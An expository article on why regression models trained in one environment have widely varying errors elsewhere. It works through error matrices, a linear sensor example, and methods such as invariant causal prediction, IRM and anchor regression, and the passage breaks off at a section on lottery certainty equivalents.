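# Regression Models Trained in One Environment: Why Their Error Elsewhere Varies So Much

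## One training environment, many possible targets

Regression predicts a number, such as the concentration of a pollutant at the kerb, from inputs such as traffic counts, wind and the hour of the day. An analyst fits a function to examples that record both the inputs and the outcome, then applies it where only the inputs are available. The usual guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, but in practice they often come from a different street, hospital or country. The error there can be close to the best achievable or many times larger, and much depends on which place supplied the training data.

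Three measures of error recur. Write $y_i$ for the true outcome of case $i$ and $\hat y_i$ for the prediction. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of $|y_i-\hat y_i|$. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$, and its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the outcome. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so four predictions that miss by 1, 1, 1 and 9 have an MAE of 3 but an RMSE of about 4.6.

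*Leveraging Remote Traffic Data for Local Air Pollutant Estimation* (2026) estimates street air pollution in London with a cross-site model built from data at Marylebone Road, and compares it with locally fitted models and simple interpolation between stations. At Euston Road the cross-site model frequently did better than all of them, and in one scenario its RMSE was 10.60, against 15.28 for the local model. At Oxford Street it generally did worse than the alternatives. Oxford Street is only about half as far from Marylebone Road as Euston Road is, so distance did not predict where the model would do better. Two streets prove little, but it is typical for the same model to do well in one place and poorly in another.

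### Environments and the error matrix

An environment is a setting whose data follow one joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and outcome $Y$. Marylebone Road and one hospital's stream of patients are both environments. Most machine-learning papers use the term "domain", which *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines in the same way. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) uses "task" and notes that "domain" and "environment" are common names for the same thing.

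The source is the environment that supplies the training data, and the target is the environment where the model has to work. A model's home error is its error on fresh data from its source, and its transfer error is its error in any other environment. Home error is measured on fresh data because a flexible model can more or less memorise the cases it was fitted to.

With several environments to hand, an analyst can fit one model in each and test every model everywhere. The results make up an error matrix, with one row per source and one column per target. Here is one for three streets, with invented mean absolute errors:

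| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 7 | 18 |

The diagonal shows the home errors, meaning each model's error in the environment where it was trained. Each row shows one model's errors across environments, as in the London comparison. Each column shows how models trained in different environments perform on the same target. For example, someone who needs predictions for street A but has no data from it will be off by 6 on average with B's data and by 15 with C's. The variation within a column needs explaining, and it matters in practice because people who deploy a model usually know where they want to use it and have some choice about, or at least some interest in, where the training data came from.

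Few matrices of this kind have been published. In *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models*, Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025) computed one across five public screening datasets for each of six models that predict how strongly a cancer drug inhibits a cell line. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the test dataset's mean outcome, and negative for a worse model. A neural network called UNO scored 0.796 when trained and tested on CCLE, and 0.631 when trained on CTRPv2 and tested on CCLE. UNO also scored 0.774 when trained and tested on gCSI, the smallest dataset, but models trained on gCSI mostly scored near zero or below on the other datasets.

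### Why errors in different columns do not compare

In the invented table, A's model has an error of 9 in B and 21 in C. It is tempting to conclude that it transfers much worse to C. But C's own model has an error of 18 in C, while B's own model has an error of 5 in B. Measured against what local data could achieve, A's model loses 4 in B and only 3 in C. Street C is just hard to predict. (The gap between transfer error and the error of the best model of the same class fitted to the target itself is the excess error, and the linear case that follows gives its formula.)

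In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) make the same argument using wheat photographs. Some regions plant more densely than others, and densely packed wheat heads are harder to detect. A detector trained in Europe may therefore score worse in North America even if training on a different continent did it no harm. They advise keeping the test environment fixed and varying the training data. Because this can require a lot of labelled target data, they often train on a mixture of source and target data instead and test only on the target.

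The distortion can be large in hospital data. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, predicted quantities such as the logarithm of blood creatinine in nine intensive-care databases from three continents. Errors differed between databases by much more than any training method could reduce them, and the databases with the largest errors were not necessarily the ones that had shifted most. The researchers therefore estimated how many local patients a locally trained model would need to match the imported one. At a children's hospital in China, it needed fewer than 100, which marks the hospital as the target of the nine that differed most from the training data. This measure is not perfectly neutral either, because some outcomes are easier to learn from a few cases, but it is much better than raw squared error.

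*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) is a benchmark for regression on tabular data. One of its tasks is to predict the power a cargo ship draws, with the data split by time and wind speed. Ordinary training gave a validation MAE of about 1,002 kW under familiar conditions and 628 kW under unfamiliar ones. On the final test sets the order reversed, with 996 kW under familiar conditions and 1,576 kW under unfamiliar ones. Validation error was probably lower under unfamiliar conditions because those cases were easier.

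Errors also can't be compared directly when their units or scales differ. Kolesnikov's third dataset has errors of 1.35 and 1.74 degrees Celsius, which nobody would compare with errors in kilowatts, but it is easy to make the same mistake when the units match and the scales differ. An error of 5,000 dollars is more serious where incomes vary by 10,000 dollars than where they vary by 60,000. A normalised transfer error, like the one used for the lottery subject pools below, solves this problem if the normalising quantity comes from the target. Partin and colleagues also report scores divided by the *source's* home score, and they note that this made their weakest model look robust because its home score was already poor and had little room to fall.

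### Seeds and samples

Two other kinds of variation can be mistaken for a difference between sources. The first comes from the training procedure. A number called the seed determines the random choices made when training a neural network, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that changing only the seed can produce image classifiers that perform alike on ordinary test data but substantially differently on corrupted images. There are several ways to make the same predictions on the home data, and the seed affects which one the model learns. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that comparisons between medical imaging models should account for this variation separately, because two versions of the same model trained with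 different seeds can differ by a statistically significant amount.

Repeating the training shows whether a difference in scores is larger than the variation between runs. In the ship data, the error had an uncertainty of 35 kW across repeats of the whole procedure under familiar conditions and 133 kW under unfamiliar ones. A 100 kW difference between entries in a column for unfamiliar conditions would therefore be within the uncertainty. In the drug data, UNO's home scores varied across ten data splits with a standard deviation of at most 0.025, so a gap of 0.5 in $R^2$ between sources is far larger than that variation.

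The other kind is sampling noise. A source's data are a finite sample from its distribution, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different model. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) separates this from a true difference between environments with a short identity. Let $\theta(P)$ be some quantity of interest in the source distribution $P$, for instance the slope of pollution on traffic, let $\theta(Q)$ be the same quantity in the target distribution $Q$, and let hats mark estimates from data. Then

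$$\hat\theta_Q-\hat\theta_P=\big[\hat\theta_Q-\theta(Q)\big]+\big[\theta(Q)-\theta(P)\big]+\big[\theta(P)-\hat\theta_P\big].$$

The outer brackets shrink as the samples grow, but the middle one does not depend on sample size. If the slope is 0.5 on one street and 0.8 on another, ten more years of measurements on the first street will only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. *Calibrated inference* (2022) calls this extra component distributional uncertainty and treats the case where it is about as large as the sampling error, which would make an ordinary confidence interval too narrow.

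The variation of interest within a column is what would remain if every source had unlimited data. Real matrices rarely isolate it. CTRPv2, the best source in the drug comparison, has 286,665 measurements on 494 drugs, while gCSI has 4,941 on 16. Partin and colleagues attribute CTRPv2's advantage to its size and diversity together. One way to separate the two effects would be to cut CTRPv2 to the size of gCSI while keeping its range of drugs.

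### What can differ between two environments

Any joint distribution factors as $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, where $P(X)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(Y\mid X)$ is how the outcome is distributed given the input. Either factor can change from the training environment to a target environment.

Under covariate shift, only the distribution of the inputs changes. One street may carry more lorries than another, but each lorry adds the same amount of pollution on both. Under concept shift, the relationship between the inputs and the output changes. For example, the same traffic leaves more pollution in a street enclosed by tall buildings than in an open one. Which label applies depends on what the analyst has measured. If building height is added to the inputs, the second example may become covariate shift.

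Concept shift often comes from differences in measurement or in human decisions. In the drug data, GDSCv1 used a different chemical test of cell survival from most of the other datasets, so the same drug on the same cells can yield a different number. In intensive care, as Londschien and colleagues explain, doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to the sickest patients, so their use is associated with higher mortality. The drugs' effect on blood pressure should be stable from hospital to hospital, but their association with death depends on local prescribing habits, and so do the predictions of a model that relies on that association.

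Coverage is how much of the target's range of inputs the source data contain. If a model is fitted to data from a street that never carries more than 500 vehicles an hour, its prediction for 2,000 depends on the model's form. A straight line keeps rising, whereas a model built from decision trees stays flat beyond the highest value in its training data. Good coverage makes covariate shift fairly harmless for a flexible model with plenty of data. It does not help with concept shift, because the relation between inputs and output differs in the target even if the source contains every input found there.

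### What the modeller has in hand

Domain generalisation means training for a target from which no data are available, whereas in domain adaptation some target data are available, often inputs without outcomes. A hospital may move from the first situation to the second within months. Londschien and colleagues found that with very few local patients it was best to use the external model unchanged, and that with more it helped to refit that model on their data. With enough local patients, the external data no longer helped, and a model trained from scratch performed best.

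Definitions of domain generalisation, such as the one in the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), allow one source or several, but Zhou and colleagues note that most research assumes several, in the hope that whatever holds across all of them will also hold in a new environment. More sources tend to help. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) trained image classifiers on one, two, three and (with artificial blends) six sources, and the gap between target error and training error usually fell as sources were added. On one target the results fluctuated, and on another the number of sources made less difference. Training on all the sources at once also makes it impossible to tell from the model which source would have been a bad one to rely on.

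### A field built on classification

Blanchard, Lee and Scott formally stated the problem in 2011, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. They wanted to sort blood cells automatically. Cell measurements vary from patient to patient, and a specialist had to sort each new sample by hand. They trained on 10 patients and tested on 25 others, with a method that uses the new patient's unlabelled cells as well as the training patients' labelled ones. By the definitions above, this is close to adaptation, and the boundary between the two has never been sharp. The method misclassified 2.29 per cent of cells, against 2.32 per cent for simply pooling the training patients. The name "domain generalisation" came with *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013).

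After a decade of work on specialised methods, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test bed, DomainBed, and compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in all. Plain training on the pooled sources, when done carefully, matched or beat the specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation. DomainBed holds out one environment at a time and trains on all the rest, so each method gets a single figure per target instead of a full column of an error matrix.

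All seven of those datasets concern classification, where the outcome is a category. Blanchard, Lee and Scott had assumed two categories only "to simplify the exposition", but later benchmarks still consisted mostly of classification tasks. Only one of the ten WILDS datasets has a real-valued target, household wealth, which is estimated from satellite images. The newer benchmark in *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) has three real-world classification datasets and one for regression. Kolesnikov's benchmark was meant to address the shortage of regression datasets, and there too no method beat plain training by a significant margin.

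When the outcome is a number, the error has no upper limit, whereas a classifier can be wrong at most 100 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues mention a person detector that came close to that limit, with 99.6 per cent accuracy on its own dataset and 11.8 per cent on another. A regression model that extends a slope beyond its data can be off by ten times the target's whole range, and under squared error a handful of such cases will outweigh thousands of good predictions. A benchmark also cannot get a single score by averaging regression errors with error rates, or with regression errors in other units. Koh and colleagues score the wealth map by the correlation between predicted and true values, which has no units and cannot exceed 1. But correlation ignores constant offsets, so a model that overestimates every village's wealth by the same large amount still scores perfectly.

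## A linear model whose inputs include an effect of the outcome

Suppose an analyst wants to predict the pollution on a street, $Y$, from two inputs. Traffic, $X_1$, is a cause of pollution. The reading of a cheap pollution sensor, $X_2$, is an effect of it. Some streets have much noisier sensors than others, but nothing else differs from street to street. With every variable measured from its mean, the model is

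$$Y = X_1 + U, \qquad X_2 = Y + V.$$

$U$ is the pollution that traffic does not account for, and $V$ is the sensor's noise. $X_1$, $U$ and $V$ are independent and normally distributed. $X_1$ and $U$ have variance 1, and $V$ has variance $s$, so environments differ only in $s$. The example is invented and very simple, but choosing the wrong source can multiply the error by nine.

An analyst who knows the traffic is missing only $U$. The difference $X_2-X_1$ equals $U+V$, which makes it a noisy measurement of $U$. The best estimate of $U$ multiplies that measurement by the share of its variance that comes from $U$, which is $1/(1+s)$. The best predictor is therefore

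$$\hat Y = X_1 + w\,(X_2 - X_1), \qquad w=\frac{1}{1+s}.$$

A precise sensor gets a weight near 1 and a poor one a weight near 0. The prediction misses by $U-w(U+V)=(1-w)U-wV$. In a target whose sensor noise has variance $t$, the mean squared error is then

$$(1-w)^2+w^2t.$$

### The error matrix

With three streets, where $s$ is 0.1, 1 and 10, the formula gives these errors:

| Source | Weight $w$ | Target $t=0.1$ | Target $t=1$ | Target $t=10$ |
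|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0.1$ | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 8.27 |
| $s=1$ | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| $s=10$ | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Traffic only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variation in these figures comes from concept shift. None of it comes from sampling, because the models behind the figures have unlimited training data. For example, if the sensor reads two units above the level expected from the traffic, the best estimate of the extra pollution is 1.8 units on the first street and 0.18 on the third.

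In the matrix, moving a model from the best sensor to the worst adds far more error than the opposite move. The model trained with the best sensor has an error of 8.27 on the worst, where a local model would have 0.91. The model trained with the worst sensor has an error of 0.83 on the best, where a local model would have 0.09. Both errors are about nine times the best achievable, but the excess error is 7.36 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. The first model puts nearly all its weight on the sensor, so nearly all of the bad sensor's noise ends up in the predictions. The model from the third street mostly ignores its sensor, so it gains little from a better one. Ignoring a useful input adds at most the error that using it would have removed, while the error added by relying on a bad input has no upper limit.

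The model with the largest home error has the smallest worst-case error. The three models have home errors of 0.09, 0.50 and 0.91, and their largest errors on any of the three streets are 8.27, 2.75 and 0.91. For any fixed $w$ above zero, the error rises with $t$, so each model has its largest error on the street with the noisiest sensor, and the model fitted there has the lowest possible error there. That model isn't the best for every street, since on the street with the best sensor its error is 0.83 and the middle street's model has an error of 0.28. But an analyst who chose a source by its home error would pick the first street, whose model has the largest error of the three where the sensor is noisiest.

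A high home error does not guarantee good transfer either, and two models with the same home error can transfer very differently. On a fourth street, $U$ has variance 10 and the sensor noise has variance 1. The model trained there gives the sensor a weight of 0.91. Its home error is also 0.91, but this time because traffic explains so little. On a street where $U$ has variance 1 and the sensor noise has variance 20, this model has an error of 16.5, while the third street's model has an error of 0.99.

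The rule in the last row ignores the sensor and has an error of 1 everywhere. It is an invariant predictor, meaning that its relation to the outcome is the same in every environment considered. It beats the trained models in only two of the nine cells, so it is usually the worse choice here. A model trained at $s$ does better than traffic alone as long as $t$ is below $2s+1$, which for the three sources means sensor noise up to 1.2, 3 and 21. Dropping the sensor therefore helps only if the target's sensor is more than about twice as noisy as the source's, or if the source's sensor was so good that even modest noise is a large change. Someone who knew the model could work out $t$ from the spread of the target's sensor readings, but in general the sources cannot be ranked from the target's inputs alone, as a later section explains.

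### A formula for the excess error

The same calculation works for any linear model under squared error. Let $b_s$ be the coefficients of the best linear model in the source, $b_t$ those of the best linear model in the target, and $M_t=E_t[XX^\top]$ the target's second-moment matrix, which holds the average product of every pair of inputs. Then

$$\text{transfer error}=\text{target's best error}+(b_s-b_t)^\top M_t\,(b_s-b_t).$$

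The source model's error is the sum of two parts, $Y-X^\top b_s=(Y-X^\top b_t)+X^\top(b_t-b_s)$. The first part is the error of the target's own best model. It is uncorrelated with every input, because otherwise changing the coefficients would have reduced it. The cross term therefore vanishes when the sum is squared and averaged, and the excess error is the average square of the second part.

The cell with source 0.1 and target 10 makes a good check. The source coefficients on $(X_1,X_2)$ are $(1/11,\,10/11)$ and the target's are $(10/11,\,1/11)$, so they differ by $9/11$ in opposite directions. In the target $X_1$ has variance 1, $X_2$ has variance 12, and their average product is 1. The excess error is then

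$$\left(\tfrac{9}{11}\right)^2(1-2+12)=\tfrac{81}{11}\approx 7.36,$$

and adding the target's best error of $10/11$ gives 8.27, as in the table.

If we swap the training and target environments, the coefficients differ by the same amount. But $X_2$ now has variance 2.1 in the target, so the bracket shrinks from 11 to 1.1 and the excess error falls to 0.74. The two excess errors differ because each depends on how much the inputs vary in the target along the direction in which the coefficients differ. If the inputs barely vary in that direction, even a badly wrong coefficient adds little error.

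### Estimation error and coverage

With finite data, the estimated coefficients also miss $b_s$. Suppose the linear model is correctly specified, so that the same coefficients $b$ hold in source and target, and let the noise around the line have variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ source cases, the errors in the estimated coefficients have a covariance of about $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}M_s^{-1}$, where $M_s$ is the source's second-moment matrix. Inserting this into the excess-error formula gives an expected excess of about

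$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{trace}\!\left(M_s^{-1}M_t\right).$$

If the inputs have the same distribution in source and target, the trace is the number of coefficients. Poor coverage in the source makes it larger. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs, traffic and wind, both have variance 1 in the target, and the source is a sheltered street where traffic also has variance 1 but wind has a variance of only 0.01. The trace is then $1+100=101$ instead of 2. With $\sigma^2=1$ and 1,000 cases, the expected excess is 0.101 in the target and 0.002 in the source. Wind varies so little in the source data that the estimated wind slope is typically off by about 0.3. This error hardly matters on the sheltered street, where wind stays nearly constant, but it affects every prediction on an exposed street.

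*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) proves a more conservative version of this result that holds with high probability. It replaces the trace with the number of inputs times the largest ratio of target spread to source spread in any direction. The paper also shows that if a source model would have some excess error even with unlimited data, its excess error can approach that limit more slowly, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$.

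For the worst cell of the matrix, the estimation term with 1,000 cases is only about 0.001. The difference in coefficients contributes 7.36, and more source data would not reduce it.

### Invariant causal prediction

Before using a model in a new environment, an analyst may want to know which relations hold everywhere. Several methods try to identify them by comparing environments.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from an idea about causes. If a set of inputs contains all the direct causes of the outcome, the outcome should depend on them in the same way in every environment, provided that nothing interferes with the outcome itself. An incomplete set of causes, or a set that includes effects, carries no such assurance. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every possible set of inputs:

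1. For each set, test whether a single linear model fits all environments, with the same coefficients and the same noise.
2. Keep every set that passes.
3. Report only the inputs that belong to all the sets kept.

They propose two tests for the first step. The first fits the regression on all environments except one, checks whether its predictions for that environment are off by more than chance would explain, and repeats this for each environment in turn. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. If the assumptions hold and the test uses a 5 per cent significance level, the probability that every reported input is a true cause is at least 95 per cent. The search is long because 20 inputs already have about a million subsets.

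Applied to the three streets with unlimited data, the test gives:

| Inputs in the set | Coefficient on $X_2$ at $s=0.1,\,1,\,10$ | Leftover variance | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2, 2, 2 | yes |
| $X_1$ | none | 1, 1, 1 | yes |
| $X_2$ | 0.95, 0.67, 0.17 | 0.10, 0.67, 1.67 | no |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.50, 0.91 | no |

The method correctly rejects both sets that contain the sensor. But it accepts the empty set as well as the set containing only traffic, because pollution has the same variance on all three streets. These two sets have no input in common, so the method reports nothing. It can report traffic only if the distribution of traffic also differs between streets. If a fourth street had traffic with variance 4, pollution there would have variance 5, and the method would reject the empty set and report $X_1$. The result therefore depends on what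 changes between the environments as well as how many there are.

Peters and colleagues point out that with only one environment and jointly normal data, every set of inputs passes the test. An ordinary regression on any set leaves errors that are independent of the inputs in that set, and there is no second environment in which the coefficients could differ. On the street with the best sensor, the error variance is 1 using traffic alone, 0.10 using the sensor alone and 0.09 using both. All three models are valid descriptions of that street, so they can only be compared by fit, which favours the two that use the sensor.

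An analyst with data from one place can sometimes split it into several environments. Peters and colleagues allow splitting by a variable that the outcome cannot have influenced, such as one that came before it in time. The guarantee against false causes still holds after the split, but the pieces may not differ enough to identify any causes. Pooling environments gives each test more data but leaves fewer contrasts to test.

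### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching over subsets of the inputs makes little sense when the inputs are pixels, since no single pixel causes anything. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore looks for a transformation of the inputs such that the same final predictor, applied to the transformed inputs, is the best one in every training environment. A neural network can learn this transformation.

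The opening example from Arjovsky and colleagues has the same structure as the street model, with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$, but the noise that varies is in $X_1$ and $Y$ instead of the sensor. Their two training environments have noise variances of 10 and 20, for which the best weights on the effect are 0.91 and 0.95. Pooling the two environments would therefore put a large weight on the effect. Minimising the worst error across them would do the same, because Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. (On the three streets, minimising the worst error gives $w=1/11$, which is small but not zero.) Invariant causal prediction also has trouble with this example, because it requires the leftover noise to be the same in every environment, and here the noise in $Y$ changes.

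Finding such a transformation exactly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another. They replace it with a penalty. Let $R_e(f)$ be the error of predictor $f$ in environment $e$, and imagine multiplying all its predictions by a number $c$. If $f$ already makes the best use of its transformed inputs in that environment, nudging $c$ away from 1 should bring no improvement, so the slope of the error at $c=1$ should be zero. Training minimises

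$$\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\left.\frac{d}{dc}R_e(c f)\right|_{c=1}\right)^2\right],$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on invariance and less on fit.

For the rule $X_1+w(X_2-X_1)$ on a street with sensor noise $t$, the slope works out to

$$-2w\,\big[1-w(1+t)\big].$$

The penalty is zero when $w=0$ and when $w=1/(1+t)$, which is the ordinary best fit for that street. With only one street, the penalty has no effect, because the ordinary fit satisfies it and has lower error than $w=0$. With two streets whose sensors differ, no non-zero $w$ satisfies both equations, which leaves only $w=0$, where the model does not use the sensor. The model also does not use the sensor if the method can choose the two coefficients separately.

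Real problems are harder because the penalty is not convex in general, and training can settle on a poor solution. Each environment also contributes only one equation. For linear models with $d$ inputs and $m$ environments, Arjovsky and colleagues find that the candidates satisfying all the equations still form a surface of more than $d-m$ dimensions. Three environments therefore leave a wide choice of models when there are hundreds of inputs.

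### Anchor regression

Both methods above look for a relation that does not change at all. *Anchor regression* (2018) introduced a compromise for when shifts in the target will probably resemble those in the training data but may be larger. An anchor is a variable that records where the variation comes from, such as the street, the hospital or the period. The method splits each prediction error into a part the anchor predicts linearly and a remainder. It then minimises the average square of the remainder plus $\gamma$ times the average square of the predictable part.

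If the anchor is a label for the environment, the predictable part is the average error in each environment. At $\gamma=1$ the two parts count equally and the method is ordinary least squares. At $\gamma=0$ it ignores differences between environment averages. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, it approaches two-stage least squares, an older technique that estimates a causal effect using only the variation that the anchor produces in the inputs. According to *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020), statisticians had an equivalent family of estimators in the 1950s, but intended it to make two-stage least squares less erratic, not to protect against shifts. Computing the estimate takes only an ordinary regression, after multiplying the anchor-predicted part of the data by $\sqrt\gamma$.

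On the three streets, anchor regression with the street label as the anchor gives the same result as pooled regression for any $\gamma$, with $w=0.21$ and errors of 0.62, 0.67 and 1.07. The sensors differ in how noisy they are, but all of them are correct on average, so the average residual is zero on every street for any weight $w$.

The method does help if the sensors have different offsets. Suppose the sensor noise on two streets has variance 1, but one sensor reads one unit too high and the other reads one unit too low. The method then minimises $(1-w)^2+w^2+\gamma w^2$, which gives the sensor a weight of $w=1/(2+\gamma)$. Ordinary regression gives it a weight of 1/3, and $\gamma=10$ reduces this to 1/12. The lower weight raises the error on the training streets from 0.67 to 0.85, but lowers it from 1.67 to 0.92 on a street whose sensor reads 3.2 units too high. The quantity minimised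 is the error on a street with an offset of $\sqrt\gamma$, so choosing $\gamma$ means choosing how large an offset to prepare for.

*Anchor regression* recommends choosing an anchor that matches the shift the analyst fears, such as one that encodes location for robustness across locations. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) explains that the anchor may also affect the outcome directly, which two-stage least squares does not allow. The coefficients then need not describe a causal effect, but *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) notes that the method was never meant to estimate one, and that it still gives a definite answer with fewer anchors than inputs, where two-stage least squares may not. With a single environment, the environment label is constant, so there are no differences between averages to penalise and $\gamma$ has no effect.

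### Predicting a sensor reading in a light tunnel

In most real datasets, nobody knows for certain which inputs are causes. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe a machine they built in which the causes are known. It is a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, two polarising filters on motorised frames, and light sensors before, between and after the filters. The tunnel provides 41 variables besides its camera images. A computer can set 32 of them directly, and it records the measurements.

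The task was to predict the infrared reading of the first sensor, which sits between the lamp and the filters. Gamella and colleagues trained on 100 observations from a single environment, the tunnel's reference setting, and measured home error on another 1,000 observations from that setting. They then changed one thing at a time and took 1,000 observations after each change. They altered the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights, the exposure times of several light detectors, and the angle of the first filter.

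The comparison included five linear models, fitted by ordinary least squares, and a baseline that always predicted the average of the training data. The first model used only the red brightness, the second added green, and the third added blue, so it included the three lamp settings that cause the reading. The fourth added the visible-light reading from the same sensor. The fifth used five other sensor readings and no lamp settings.

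By mean absolute error, the model with the three lamp settings was the most stable across all the environments. The models that added or substituted other sensor readings did better in the training environment, but did worse wherever a change affected those readings directly or indirectly. The street model predicts this pattern. The visible-light and infrared readings both respond to the same lamp, so each predicts the other well in the training environment, even though the visible-light reading is not an effect of the infrared reading. A longer exposure time on the visible-light detector changes its reading but not the infrared reading, which makes the fitted coefficient wrong. The baseline had a constant error except when the lamp changed, much as the empty set passed the test on the three streets until the traffic changed.

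The experimenters knew that the lamp settings were the causes because they had built the machine, and they used this knowledge, rather than the data, to choose the stable model. With one training environment, no invariance test could have identified the lamp settings, and other models had lower errors in that environment. The result supports the claim that a model restricted to true causes has a steady error across environments, but it does not show that anyone could have found that model from the 100 observations.

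Flexible models also failed when conditions changed. In a companion wind tunnel, Gamella and colleagues trained a neural network on 4,000 pressure curves to estimate how far a hatch was open. Setting the barometer to average more readings for each measurement was enough to make the network fail. They present the tunnels as a test that methods should pass, but caution that success there may not carry over to more complex systems.

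### Does invariance help when data are limited?

An analyst may have plenty of source data, a rough idea of the causes, and a handful of labelled cases from the target. Kostin and colleagues study this situation for linear regression. They list input sets that might be invariant, fit one model per set on the source data, and use the target cases to choose among the models.

Their worked example has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two effects, $X_3$ and $X_4$, with every noise term of variance 1. In the target, both causes and the first effect shift upwards by $t$, while the second effect keeps its relation to the outcome. With unlimited source data the target errors are:

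| Inputs used | Target error |
|---|---|
| Both causes | $1$ |
| Both causes and the stable effect | $1/2$ |
| All four inputs | $1/3+t^2/9$ |

An effect of the outcome is thus worth keeping if its relation to the outcome does not change. Using only the causes doubles the error and makes the model no more stable. The model with all four inputs is not invariant, but it still has the lowest error of the three until $t$ exceeds about 1.22, or roughly 1.2 standard deviations of the noise. As in the streets example, invariance reduces error only when the shift is fairly large.

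Even when every input that invariant causal prediction reports is a cause of the outcome, a model built on those inputs can have unbounded target error. Suppose, in this example, that the analyst has two source environments that differ only in $X_1$. The method then reports only $X_1$, which is a cause. But a model that uses $X_1$ and leaves out $X_2$ misses the shift in $X_2$, so its target error is $2+t^2$, which grows without limit as $t$ grows. Invariant risk minimisation does no better here and produces the same model as ordinary training on the pooled sources.

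The main theorem gives the number of target labels needed to choose the better of two candidate models. This number is proportional to $1/\Delta$, where the margin $\Delta$ is the difference between the models' target errors. Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably choose with fewer labels, up to a constant factor. In their example, the margin between the four-input model and the best invariant model is 0.83 at $t=3$ and 0.06 at $t=1$. Telling the two apart therefore takes about 15 times as many labels at the smaller shift, but choosing the wrong model there also adds far less error.

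The procedure first fits a model to half of the target cases and discards every source model whose predictions are too far from it. If none remains, it returns the target model, which protects against doing worse than ignoring the source. Otherwise it combines the remaining models using the other half of the target cases, discards those that are far from the combination, and repeats. In simulations with 1,000 source cases, four target labels were too few to rule out the bad source models at medium shifts, and the error rose above that of the invariant model. With eight labels the error was markedly smaller.

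Kostin and colleagues also used the light tunnel. They took three source environments with 10,000 observations each, hid some of the variables, and chose as the target an environment in which the exposure time of the first sensor's visible-light detector was different. Averaged over 50 runs, the pooled source model had the highest error in the target, followed by anchor regression and then by the model built on the output of invariant causal prediction. Their own procedure had a low error with few target labels, and with more labels it still did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target sample.

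Invariant causal prediction failed on their second dataset, which records the activity of ten genes in human cells after experimenters suppressed one gene or another. The task was to predict one gene's activity from the other nine. No set of inputs passed the invariance test, probably because many unmeasured genes affect the measured ones, so the method could only predict a constant. The researchers had to use all 512 possible subsets of inputs as candidates, as they would with no causal knowledge.

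In a third test, Kostin and colleagues predicted the lamp's brightness from photographs of the tunnel's interior, using features from a pretrained image model. With three source environments, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation produced nearly the same model, and both had high errors in the target environment. They attribute this to the small variety of environments and the richness of the features, which together gave the methods too many ways to satisfy their constraints. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similarly found that specialised methods didn't help in image classification.

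The conditions in these experiments were about as favourable to invariance as they could be. The targets in the tunnel-sensor and gene experiments had strong shifts, and in the gene data the researchers deliberately chose the environment whose inputs had shifted most. According to their theory, causal knowledge helps most in such cases, so the experiments provide little evidence about milder shifts. The guarantees cover linear models with bounded data, and the causal results assume that the outcome's own mechanism does not change. The procedure needs two constants, which the researchers set by a rule of thumb that may not meet the theorem's conditions. It also needs labelled cases from the target, at least in proportion to the number of inputs, so it can't be used to make predictions before any outcomes there are known.

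## Predicting what people will pay for a lottery, across 44 subject pools

In the street example, models went wrong because they relied on an input that the outcome affected, and that input's reliability varied. In experiments on gambling choices, the experimenter chooses the gambles before anyone answers, so the inputs cannot depend on the answers. Transfer errors still vary enormously. This seems to be mainly because different experiments use different gambles.

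In economics, a lottery is a gamble, such as a 50 per cent chance of winning 10 dollars and otherwise nothing. A person's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the sure amount they would find exactly as good. Someone whose certainty equivalent for this lottery is 3 dollars would rather have 4 dollars for certain than play, but would rather play than take 2. Each lottery here has two possible prizes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a probability $p$ of getting $z_1$, the larger one in absolute size. These three numbers are the inputs, and the certainty equivalent is the outcome.

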